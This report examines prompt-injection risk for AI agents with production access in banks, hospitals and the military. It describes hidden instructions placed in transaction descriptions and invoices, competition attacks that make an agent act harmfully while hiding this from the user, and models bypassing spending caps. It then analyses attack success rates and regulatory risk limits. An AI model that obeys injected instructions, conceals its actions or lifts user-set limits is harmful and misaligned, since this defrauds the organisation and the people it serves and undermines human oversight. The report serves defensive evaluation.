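# Security requirements for AI agents with production access in finance, healthcare and defence

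## AI agents on live systems and how attackers can misuse them

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out through tools, such as a database query, an email account or a payment interface. A chatbot without tools only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can look up a record, act on what it finds and continue to the next step without human intervention.

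This matters most once an organisation gives the agent production access, meaning permission to read or change live systems and data rather than test copies. Many organisations are moving towards this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with agents. In May, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance describes agents as increasingly part of mission-critical environments.

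### What production access allows

A bank might run a payment agent that reads invoices and emails from suppliers, updates a supplier's bank details when they change, and releases the payments. The bank can grant this access in steps, and each step changes what an attacker could do with the agent.

With read access, the agent looks up invoices, contracts and past payments and answers questions about them. At worst, someone learns information they shouldn't, or staff act on a false answer. With permission to draft, the agent also fills in a payment or a new account number for an employee to approve. With permission to execute, it changes the account number and releases the money itself, so a payment may reach a fraudster before anyone checks it.

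The last step is permission to change configuration, meaning the rules the agent works under, such as the payment limit, the list of approved suppliers and which transactions need a second signature. An attacker who can change these rules can remove the limits on every later payment. PYMNTS reported in *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) that nine of ten frontier models bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps in tests at Cornell Tech and Yale.

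A hospital agent that edits medication orders could change a dose before a nurse gives it. A military logistics agent that reroutes supplies could send fuel to the wrong place while a unit waits for it.

Banks, hospitals and armed forces are regulated in the sense that they work under a licence or authorisation that can be withdrawn. They also owe duties to people outside the organisation, such as depositors, patients, or civilians near a military operation. They must report serious incidents, and outside examiners can demand evidence that their controls work. For armed forces, these examiners usually still belong to the government, but they are not the team that built the system. A bank therefore can't decide on its own how much hijacking of its payment agent to tolerate, while a company with an internal scheduling assistant largely can.

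The terminology in US rules for these sectors has recently changed. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines the new term using the existing legal definition of AI, so it covers the same systems and does not refer to machines that surpass human ability. Both terms still appear on agency websites. According to Dickey's legal analysis of 30 September, *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

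### How an attacker gets instructions in

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions in, as when a customer tells a bank's chatbot to ignore its rules and reveal somebody else's balance. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in content the agent will read later, which requires no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. If a candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve them for interview, the model may do so.

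*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of indirect prompt injection on Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The tester sent the target €0.02 and wrote instructions into the transfer's description field. When the target later asked the bank's assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant fetched the records and passed them to the model, including the description. The result could be a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app, with no further action by the attacker after the transfer. A company that sells protection against such attacks ran the test, and nobody lost money. The attack needed only the lowest level of access, since the assistant only read records and answered a question.

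This attack has also appeared in payment fraud. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The emails impersonated a cybersecurity company and went mostly to financial controllers, with invoices for around $88,000 and an expiring discount to rush payment. They looked like ordinary invoice fraud to a human reader, but they also contained invisible text with instructions for any agent that summarised or acted on them. The campaign is good evidence that fraudsters are trying the technique on people who release payments, though it reveals little about how often it works.

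In November CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, warned of AI-assisted attacks that abuse trusted business workflows to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The warning is about attackers using AI, not hijacking a bank's own agent, but a payment agent would be part of the kind of workflow they target.

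A successful injection can also be hard to notice. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public competition in which attackers had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. A spoofed marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline. Many products show a history of the agent's tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Each of the 13 models in the competition was vulnerable to some attacks, though the attack success rate varied widely between models.

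### Why the weakness persists

Programmers have largely solved SQL injection, a problem in older software that looks similar. An attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command and the user's input apart, so the database can never treat the input as a command.

Nobody has an equivalent for language models. The bank's instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's invoice all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), and the model predicts what comes next. Nothing in that sequence guarantees that the model will treat the invoice only as data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be.

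Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed by training models to prioritise the developer's instructions, marking outside content as data, or running a detector on all input. All of these add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none built in. Blocking known bad phrases is weaker still, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged program that someone without its privileges can trick into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix a classic confused deputy, but he regards language models as inherently confusable and says they may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

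In August 2026 Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in its coding agent. The programmer Simon Willison, who helped coin the term "prompt injection" in 2022, wanted more independent confirmation. He also doubted the defence could stop installation instructions that look routine but fetch a malicious software package. The result is real progress for one product, but it doesn't supply the missing boundary. The test also didn't cover systems such as a bank might build by connecting a model to its own payment system and its suppliers' emails.

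### The dangerous combination

How much harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the agent can access. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) considers the most dangerous combination to be access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the agent to collect private data and send it to the attacker. If any of the three is missing, this attack does not work.

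The payment agent has all three. It holds suppliers' account details and payment histories, reads invoices that anyone can send, and answers emails. Data can also leave by routes much less obvious than an email to a stranger. In a case from May 2026 that Willison recorded, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could contain images hosted elsewhere, and when the user opened a message, the request for the image carried data out to the attacker.

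Willison's combination is about stealing data, and it is arguably too lenient a test for agents that act. A fraudster who wants the payment agent to send money to his account doesn't need any private data. He only needs the agent to read his email and be able to change an account number. The danger is therefore better described as private data, untrusted content and a way to act or send data out, with the warning that the last two together can do serious damage even without the first. David C's rule of thumb, which fits this broader version, is to assume that an injection will have the worst impact an attacker could achieve with direct control of the agent's tools.

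Requiring an employee to approve each action is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Willison reported that Anthropic tested 1,053 paid developers by replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. Payment clerks might do better than developers. Narrower permissions don't depend on anyone's attention, because they remove the agent's ability to take the dangerous action.

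### A survey of 100 agents

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) provides evidence on how common these conditions are in products that organisations use. In June 2026 it scored 100 production agents in ten classes, from coding tools to business process agents. Adversa AI, which sells agent security, leads the project, with contributors and reviewers from several standards and industry bodies.

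Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* sets out the scoring. Each agent gets three numbers:

- Attack surface, from 1 to 10, is how easily someone can compromise the agent. It combines ten weighted factors, with tool execution (15%) and external data (14%) counting most. Published attacks on that particular agent raise the score.
- Blast radius, also from 1 to 10, is how much damage a compromised agent can do. Its six factors include access to credentials and authority to act without approval.
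- Defence controls, from 0 to 15, adds up five factors worth up to three points each: input filtering, isolation, limits on actions, output filtering and monitoring.

The first and third numbers place the agent in one of four groups.

| Group | Attack surface | Defence controls | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified Leaders | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |
| Tight Operators | below 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
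| Exposed Giants | 5 or more | below 7 | 40% |
| Humble Providers | below 5 | below 7 | 16% |

Of the agents surveyed, 56% fall below the survey's own threshold for adequate defence. The split between high and low attack surface is less reliable. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* reports that 98% of the agents had Willison's combination, and the published scoring rules give any such agent at least 4.8 on attack surface. Yet 49 of the 100 agents score below 5. If the June figures used those rules, at least 47 agents must score between 4.8 and 5, just below the cutoff for the high group. Most agents with a "low" attack surface in this survey therefore still have the dangerous combination.

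The survey also boils the three numbers down to one composite score, where A is attack surface, B is blast radius and D is defence controls:

$$\text{AIRQ} = B \times \frac{A \cdot D/7 + 5}{A + 5}$$

At D = 7 the fraction equals 1, so the score equals the blast radius. If two agents have identical, adequate defences, one with a blast radius of 8 falls in the suggested "minimal risk" band, while one with a blast radius of 3 falls in the "high risk" band. The score is designed this way to reward capability that comes with matching defences. This makes it an odd basis for a bank's purchasing decision, and the three separate scores are more useful.

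Some of the other findings apply directly to the payment agent. In 38% of cases, the agent completes irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly react, and 37% of agents do well on logging but poorly on the defences that prevent or limit harm. The logs may also mislead, because a hijacked agent acts under its operator's identity or a service account, so its entries look legitimate. No public evidence supports 83% of the credit given for defences. Those defences may still exist, since confidential vendor documents don't count as verification, Neelou told Help Net Security. A bank negotiating a contract can ask to see those documents.

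The method counts only vendors' default settings and relies on public evidence rather than test attacks, and the team picked the 100 agents for coverage and market relevance, so the percentages are not estimates for all deployments. A bank that hardens its agent could score quite differently. Neelou and colleagues found that the same platform's scores could differ more between configurations than whole classes of agents differ from one another, and they advise buyers to score an agent twice, once as shipped and once as configured.

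For regulated settings, they recommend Tight Operators, which are narrow agents with strong controls. Business process agents, probably the closest class to the payment agent, were among the best defended in the survey, while coding agents and agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse did worst. The main risk they see for a narrow agent is that its scope will grow. A bank might approve an agent that reads invoices, then let it update supplier records, then let it release small payments, all without repeating the initial review.

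## What an attack success rate measures

Testers measure an attack success rate (ASR) by running prompt injections against an agent under stated conditions and reporting how often the attacker reached their goal. Neelou and colleagues instead scored agents from public documents, without attacking any of them.

Testers commonly calculate an attack success rate over either attempts or scenarios. A scenario is one task with one planted goal, such as a request to summarise invoices when one invoice contains an instruction to change an account number. A rate calculated over scenarios also needs an attempt budget, *k*, the number of tries the attacker gets at each scenario before testers record the attack as failed.

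$$\text{ASR}_{\text{attempts}} = \frac{\text{successful attempts}}{\text{all attempts}} \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{scenarios}}(k) = \frac{\text{scenarios broken within } k \text{ attempts}}{\text{all scenarios}}$$

The attempt rate and the scenario rate can be far apart for the same test, and a vendor could truthfully put either in a sales document. In July 2026 Anthropic published the system card (the safety document a developer releases with a model) for Claude Opus 5. One coding test in it had 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. About 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, or 0.56%, but those successes were spread across 13 scenarios, so the scenario rate was 32.5%.

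The distribution of successes across scenarios also matters. When Opus 5 operated a graphical desktop, the success rate per attempt was almost the same, 0.54%, but all of the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded in about 7.5% of attempts in that scenario and failed in all 200 attempts in each of the other 13. A bank would want to know whether its payment agent resembles the weak scenario, but it can't learn that from either rate.

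### The attacker's tries and skill

A language model can respond differently to the same input on different runs, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, reports tests of attacks with five malicious goals by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The average success rate was 57% when CAISI staff tried each attack once, and rose to 80% when they tried each one 25 times.

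The same NIST test is better known for showing how much the success rate depends on who writes the attacks. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich, which simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded against it only 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with red teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on different ones. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

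The agent had not changed, so the 11% success rate mostly reflected how old the earlier attacks were. The team wrote the new attacks for office tasks, but they also worked in the other three settings, including banking. This suggests that an attacker may not need to know a bank's internal set-up to succeed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates are now only of historical interest, but the problem with fixed attacks has persisted. Anthropic encountered it in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. It had been testing desktop agents with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that learns from its failures. When Opus 4.6 used extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before acting, no attack succeeded in any scenario. Anthropic then obtained a stronger version of Shade, which succeeded against the same model in the same mode in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

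An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted for the particular system under test, as both of these were. A success rate from a fixed set of older attacks is still useful for comparing models, but it's weak evidence of how often an attacker who adapts to the system would succeed.

### One model, from 0% to 78.6%

The system card for Opus 4.6 shows how far the remaining choices can move the number. These are the rates for three surfaces, meaning the kinds of environment the agent works in:

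| Surface | Attempt budget | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 or 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Browser | 10 | 2.83% | 0.77% |
| Graphical desktop | 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Graphical desktop | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The coding and desktop figures were measured with extended thinking, and the browser figures without it. For budgets of more than one attempt, the rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

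The coding and desktop rates in the table don't show which surface is safer, because they come from different attacks. VentureBeat wrongly described the comparison as moving "that same attack" from the coding environment to a graphical system. Anthropic had strengthened the desktop attacker because the old one no longer succeeded, and with the old one the desktop rate in this mode was also 0%. Some of the gap is probably real, since an agent that works from screenshots meets untrusted content in many more places than one that edits a code repository, but the table can't show how much.

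Anthropic also notes that the desktop scenarios are simplified and always put the injection where the agent will find it. It expects lower rates in real deployments. That seems right when the attacker is an ordinary criminal who gets a few tries, but a patient attacker with a copy of the product could recreate many of the test conditions.

The last column shows what a buyer will get. Safeguards here are separate programs around the model, mainly classifiers that scan incoming content for injections and warn the model. The residual rate is the attack success rate with the stated defences switched on. For Opus 4.6 on the desktop, it was 57.1% within 200 attempts. The safeguards roughly halved the rate for a single attempt but reduced it much less when an attacker kept trying.

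Results "with safeguards" also depend on which safeguards were used. In earlier tests of its Chrome extension, Anthropic measured an attempt rate of 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, 10.8% with its old safeguards and 1.9% with improved ones. A buyer who knows only that safeguards were on can't tell whether they reduced the rate a lot or hardly at all.

Stronger filtering can also cause more false alarms, which an ASR does not count. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, the number of broken scenarios rose from one to three out of 389. By ASR alone, the update looks like a step backwards, but the new safeguards raised false alarms 15 times less often in real use. Most companies would accept that trade-off, because staff who see constant false alarms tend to stop reading them.

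### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The largest public test so far is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran in three waves over three weeks. Gray Swan hosted it, with a $40,000 prize pool and sponsors that included the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

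The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 in which the agent used specialised tools such as those for finance or healthcare, 15 in coding, and 8 in which it operated a graphical interface. Four of them were in a trial round that doesn't count towards the published rates. An attack went as follows:

1. The participant chose a scenario and a model. The platform hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each person.
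2. The participant saw the conversation so far and the exact harmful action the agent had to take, then wrote text for one marked slot, such as the body of an email.
3. The agent read that text and took a single turn, in which it could call several tools.
4. The participant saw the result and could revise the attack as often as he liked before submitting it for judging.

In most scenarios a submission had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and each score had to be above 7. One criterion was always whether the answer hid the attack from the user. Seven scenarios used only the first check and two used only the second.

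This strict definition of success lowers the rates considerably. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer also passed the second check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its answer passed the second check only 23.7% of the time, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

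Requiring concealment makes sense for an email assistant, because its user can undo the damage if he notices it. But if a payment agent sends $88,000 to a fraudster and then mentions the transfer in its summary, the bank still has to get the money back, so the bank should care more about the 2% than the 0.5%.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging, which gives 3.2% across all models. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would give 12.8%. The lower figure is closer to an attacker's real experience, because failed drafts also take time.

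Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded most often, in 8.5% of attempts. The rate for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, was 4.8%. Anthropic's three models were at 1.3% (Haiku 4.5), 1.0% (Sonnet 4.5) and 0.5% (Opus 4.5), and OpenAI's GPT-5 models were also well below most of the field. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted, and broke Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, in 13 of them (35%).

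A model's general capability, measured by its score on a hard science test, correlated only weakly with its attack success rate, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores but very different attack success rates. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the model family and how its developer trained it. A bank therefore can't assume that the most capable model available is also the hardest to hijack.

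Attacks succeeded most often in specialised tool use, the setting closest to the payment agent, at 4.82% of attempts, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training. If so, the low rate for coding may partly reflect that familiarity, and a bank with an unusual internal system shouldn't count on a rate that low.

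The organisers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 were the most dangerous, and succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One family of near-identical attacks, written to convince the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who can copy a template like this doesn't need to invent a new attack for each bank.

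Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for attacks that take place in one turn, because real attackers rarely see the whole conversation or know the exact tool call they need. They had also asked vendors to switch off any filters around the models. The description is fair for the average attempt but less convincing for the scenario rates, because successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition. With more time, attackers might well have succeeded in more of the 24 scenarios in which Opus 4.5 resisted every attack.

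The ranking is also limited because a small number of skilled people produced a large share of the successes, and effort varied between models and scenarios. In addition, Anthropic, whose models ranked best, proposed the competition and advised on its design. Hiding the model names protected against participants favouring a company, but it couldn't remove any influence Anthropic may have had on which scenarios the organisers chose. Any such influence could also affect later tests that use the Arena's attacks.

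### Rates in late 2026

Gray Swan has since turned further rounds of the competition into a fixed benchmark, which Anthropic uses in its system cards. The version in the July card has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. All the scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as destroying data or making an unintended payment. Gray Swan estimates the chance that an attacker finds a working attack within *k* tries.

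For Opus 5, that chance was 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, it was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may include some safeguards. Any resulting bias was probably against Claude.

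Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, uses an enlarged benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. On this benchmark, Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts is 4.8%, up from 2.0% in July. A bank that had entered the July figure in its risk register would have had to more than double it in September, even if its own systems had not changed. Fable 5.1 is at 1.0%, the best rival, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, is at 9.2%, and most other rivals are between 24% and 53%.

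Fable 5.1's 1.0% is the lowest rate in that comparison, but it depends on a fixed pool of attacks. In the benchmark's coding scenarios, attackers had a 0.3% chance of success within 15 tries. When Anthropic ran Shade against Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, 9.26% of attempts succeeded and Shade broke 31 of the scenarios. Anthropic's prompt injection probes inspect incoming content before the model acts on it. With the probes switched on, Shade still broke 18 scenarios.

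Gray Swan trains Shade on the coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against Fable 5.1, so even this test isn't fully adaptive. An attacker who could practise on Fable 5.1 itself might succeed more often.

Opus 5 also got worse on this coding test between the two cards, with attacks succeeding in 2.68% of attempts, up from 0.56%. A likely reason is that Anthropic's September tests included a fallback used in its live products, in which the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers when a classifier for dangerous cyber or biology content blocks a request. Opus 4.8 had been much more vulnerable in July, at 7.03%. Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic doesn't list among the models tested with this fallback, stayed at about 0.3%. If this explanation is right, a safeguard against one kind of misuse made another kind of attack easier, and customers need to know the rate for every model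 that might answer, including ones they didn't choose.

Safeguards reduce attack success rates most in browser use. VentureBeat reported from the May 2026 card for Opus 4.8 that 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The headline figure of about 30% was therefore the rate without safeguards. For Opus 5, Anthropic's July figures are 3.7% of attempts without safeguards and zero, across 129 scenarios, with its strongest safeguards, which combine the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic explains in the September card that its browser attacks came from testing the older Claude Opus 4.7, so the zero is good evidence that known attacks no longer work but weaker evidence about new ones.

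Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, though Anthropic warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

OpenAI reported its results differently. According to VentureBeat, its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in a single section, with a robustness score for known attacks on connectors (links between the model and outside services such as email). Unlike with an ASR, a higher score is better. The score covers only one surface and only attacks that OpenAI already knew about, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on a desktop to judge which company's agent is safer.

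### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026, tests newer models from all the large developers on the same tasks. PromptArmor took GDPval, an existing set of professional tasks, and inserted attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. The agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy while the attacker tries to steal data, plant ransomware or manipulate a system. These tasks are longer than most in the Arena and closer to what a bank would give an agent.

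Across the first 21 models, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases. The leaderboard gives each model five tries. The table shows some of the leaderboard's results alongside those from the two versions of Gray Swan's benchmark, where the models overlap.

| Model | Gray Swan, 28 scenarios, 15 tries | Gray Swan, 37 scenarios, 15 tries | FrontierBreach, 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | not tested | not tested | 2.4% |
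| Gemini 4 Argon | not tested | not tested | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | not tested | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not tested | not tested | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | not in the card's text | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | not tested | not in the card's text | 91.4% |

Where a Gray Swan column has no number, Anthropic quotes none for that model.

The overall 34.9% is a plain average over 21 models whose rates range from 2.4% to 91.4%, so it doesn't describe any particular agent a bank might buy. PromptArmor breaks its results down by industry, and a bank or hospital should start with the tasks closest to its own work.

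Opus 5 does worse here with five tries than it did on either Gray Swan benchmark with 15. Longer tasks and newer attacks are plausible reasons. The companies also rank differently, partly because Google and OpenAI have released newer models. The Claude models were ahead of every rival in Anthropic's cards, but here both Gemini 4 models and GPT-6 Astra are ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Fable 5.2 by more than the margin of error, but GPT-6 Astra's lead is within it.

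PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has a commercial reason to find attacks that work, and it lists high success rates against leading models first among its benchmark's advances. Anthropic likewise has a reason to publish tests in which its models resist attacks. These interests don't make the figures wrong, but a buyer who sees an attack success rate of 2.0% from a developer and 10.0% from a security vendor for the same model should look at the test conditions before deciding whom to believe.

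### What the rate leaves out

An ASR is calculated only over attempted attacks, so it doesn't measure how often attacks happen. A payment agent that reads only invoices from 20 long-standing suppliers may go years without receiving an injection, while one that reads a public inbox could receive several a day. Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low rate matters when agents process thousands of outside inputs daily. Attackers can also send the same email to every company that might have an agent reading its invoices.

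The rate also counts all successes equally, regardless of harm. CAISI's 57% average covers five malicious goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI found that stealing data succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage than the harmless email, and that running a malicious script was both likely to succeed and very harmful. For the payment agent, reading out one supplier's balance and redirecting a month of payments would each count as one success.

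Finally, most of these tests stop when the agent takes the harmful action, which in a bank may be only the first step of a theft. If the agent changes a supplier's account number, an employee might still call the supplier on the phone number already on file, or the payment system might hold the first transfer to any new account for a day. Either control could stop the theft after the test had counted the attack as successful.

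## What regulated sectors mean by acceptable risk

A bank that knows its payment agent's residual rate still has to decide whether the residual risk is low enough to go live. Residual risk is the harm the bank should expect after all its controls, so it also depends on how often attackers try and how much harm each successful attack does. In a regulated sector, the bank doesn't set the limit on this risk alone. Rules express the limit as a fixed number, a standard of reasonableness, or a decision that an accountable person or authority has to make.

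EU payment law limits risk in three ways, using fixed numbers, standards that require judgement, and decisions by the authorities. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers strong customer authentication, in which payers prove who they are with at least two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a fingerprint. A payment provider can skip this for remote card payments of up to €100 if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%. Fingerprint readers and similar devices must have a "very low probability" of accepting the wrong person, which leaves people to judge what is reasonable. Companies can use dedicated corporate payment channels without the extra authentication if the authorities "are satisfied" that these are at least as secure.

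In finance, healthcare and defence, people mostly decide what risk is acceptable by judgement. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, hospitals must reduce risk to a reasonable and appropriate level. A US military system needs an authorisation to operate, in which a named official accepts its residual risk. Under the framework of the OCC, a US bank regulator, a large bank's board approves a risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the bank has decided to bear.

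An attack success rate may not be comparable to a fixed risk limit, because the two may count different things. The comparison seems easy, which makes a fixed limit look more useful to a buyer who has an attack success rate.

### Failure bands in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as opening a relief valve when the pressure in a reactor gets too high. It sorts these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how likely they are to fail dangerously. PR electronics, an instrument maker, gives the bands as follows:

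| Level | Failures per demand, for functions needed rarely | Failures per hour, for functions needed often or constantly |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

"Rarely" means at most once a year, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, another manufacturer. The denominator in the middle column is the number of demands on the safety function. For the relief valve, a demand is an occasion when the pressure gets too high.

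Engineers derive the level they need from two other figures. As Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains, these are the demand rate *d* and the hazard rate *h*, the frequency of accidents that would be tolerable:

$$\text{allowed probability of failure on demand} = \frac{h}{d}$$

Suppose the pressure rises dangerously once every ten years and the operator can tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The valve may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which is SIL 3. If the pressure rose every year, the same tolerance would allow only one failure in 20,000 demands, which is SIL 4. Choosing the right band therefore requires a demand rate that someone has measured or can estimate.

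The calculation also depends on how often the valve fails. Suppose it gets stuck about once in 100 years and nobody notices until the yearly test. On average it will have been stuck for half a year by then, so it is out of action about 0.5% of the time. That meets SIL 2 but not SIL 3. Testing more often would reduce the time it is out of action.

This kind of estimate works for hardware that wears out or breaks at random. For design and software errors, the standard mainly prescribes careful development methods, because the same error will recur whenever the same conditions do. A language model's inability to separate instructions from data is much closer to a design error than to a hardware failure.

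The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association expects its successor in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). IEC's 2025 draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, also contains the tables of target failure rates.

### Fraud rates in EU payment rules

The EU fraud rates are closer to the payment agent's problem, because people cause fraud on purpose. These are the highest rates at which a provider can skip strong authentication, from the September 2023 text of the regulation:

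| Payments up to | Remote card payments | Remote credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

For each type of remote payment, the fraud rate is the value of unauthorised or fraudulent payments over 90 days divided by the value of all payments of that type over the same period. The first figure includes payments that were later recovered but excludes attempts that the bank blocked.

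A low fraud rate is only one of the conditions. The provider must also check each payment in real time for warning signs such as malware, unusual spending or an abnormal location. Auditors check the fraud figures every year, and the auditor must be external in the first year and at least every three years after that.

The 0.13% fraud rate is a condition for exempting payments from strong authentication, not an amount of fraud the EU regards as acceptable. A provider that exceeds its rate must tell the authorities immediately, and after two consecutive quarters above it, the provider loses the exemption for that type and size of payment. It can still process those payments, but only with strong authentication. The rule can tolerate a bad quarter because this stronger control is available.

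A fraud rate of 0.1% might look 300 times better than an attack success rate of 30%, but the two are compatible. Take a million payments of €100 each, and assume that every successful attack diverts one of them:

| Attacks | Successes at an ASR of 30% | Fraud as a share of all payments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0.003% |
| 3,333 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 3% |

The same agent could comfortably qualify for an exemption or miss every one of them, depending on how many people attack it. A bank's fraud rate also isn't enough to work out its agent's attack success rate (ASR). At a bank with 0.1% fraud, the agent might have fallen for all of 1,000 attacks or for 1% of 100,000. If attackers choose larger payments, so that each diverted payment is worth €1,000 instead of €100, the fraud rate rises roughly tenfold with no change in the ASR.

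A bank needs to know the number of attacks per payment and the relative size of the payments that attackers divert to convert one figure into the other. Banks have years of data on both for stolen cards, but hardly anyone has comparable data for prompt injection against payment agents.

### Spoof ceilings in biometric certification

Biometric certification limits a measure much closer to an attack success rate (ASR). Testers present a fake fingerprint, a mask or a photograph to a device and record the share of these attacks that succeed. This share doesn't depend on how often attacks occur.

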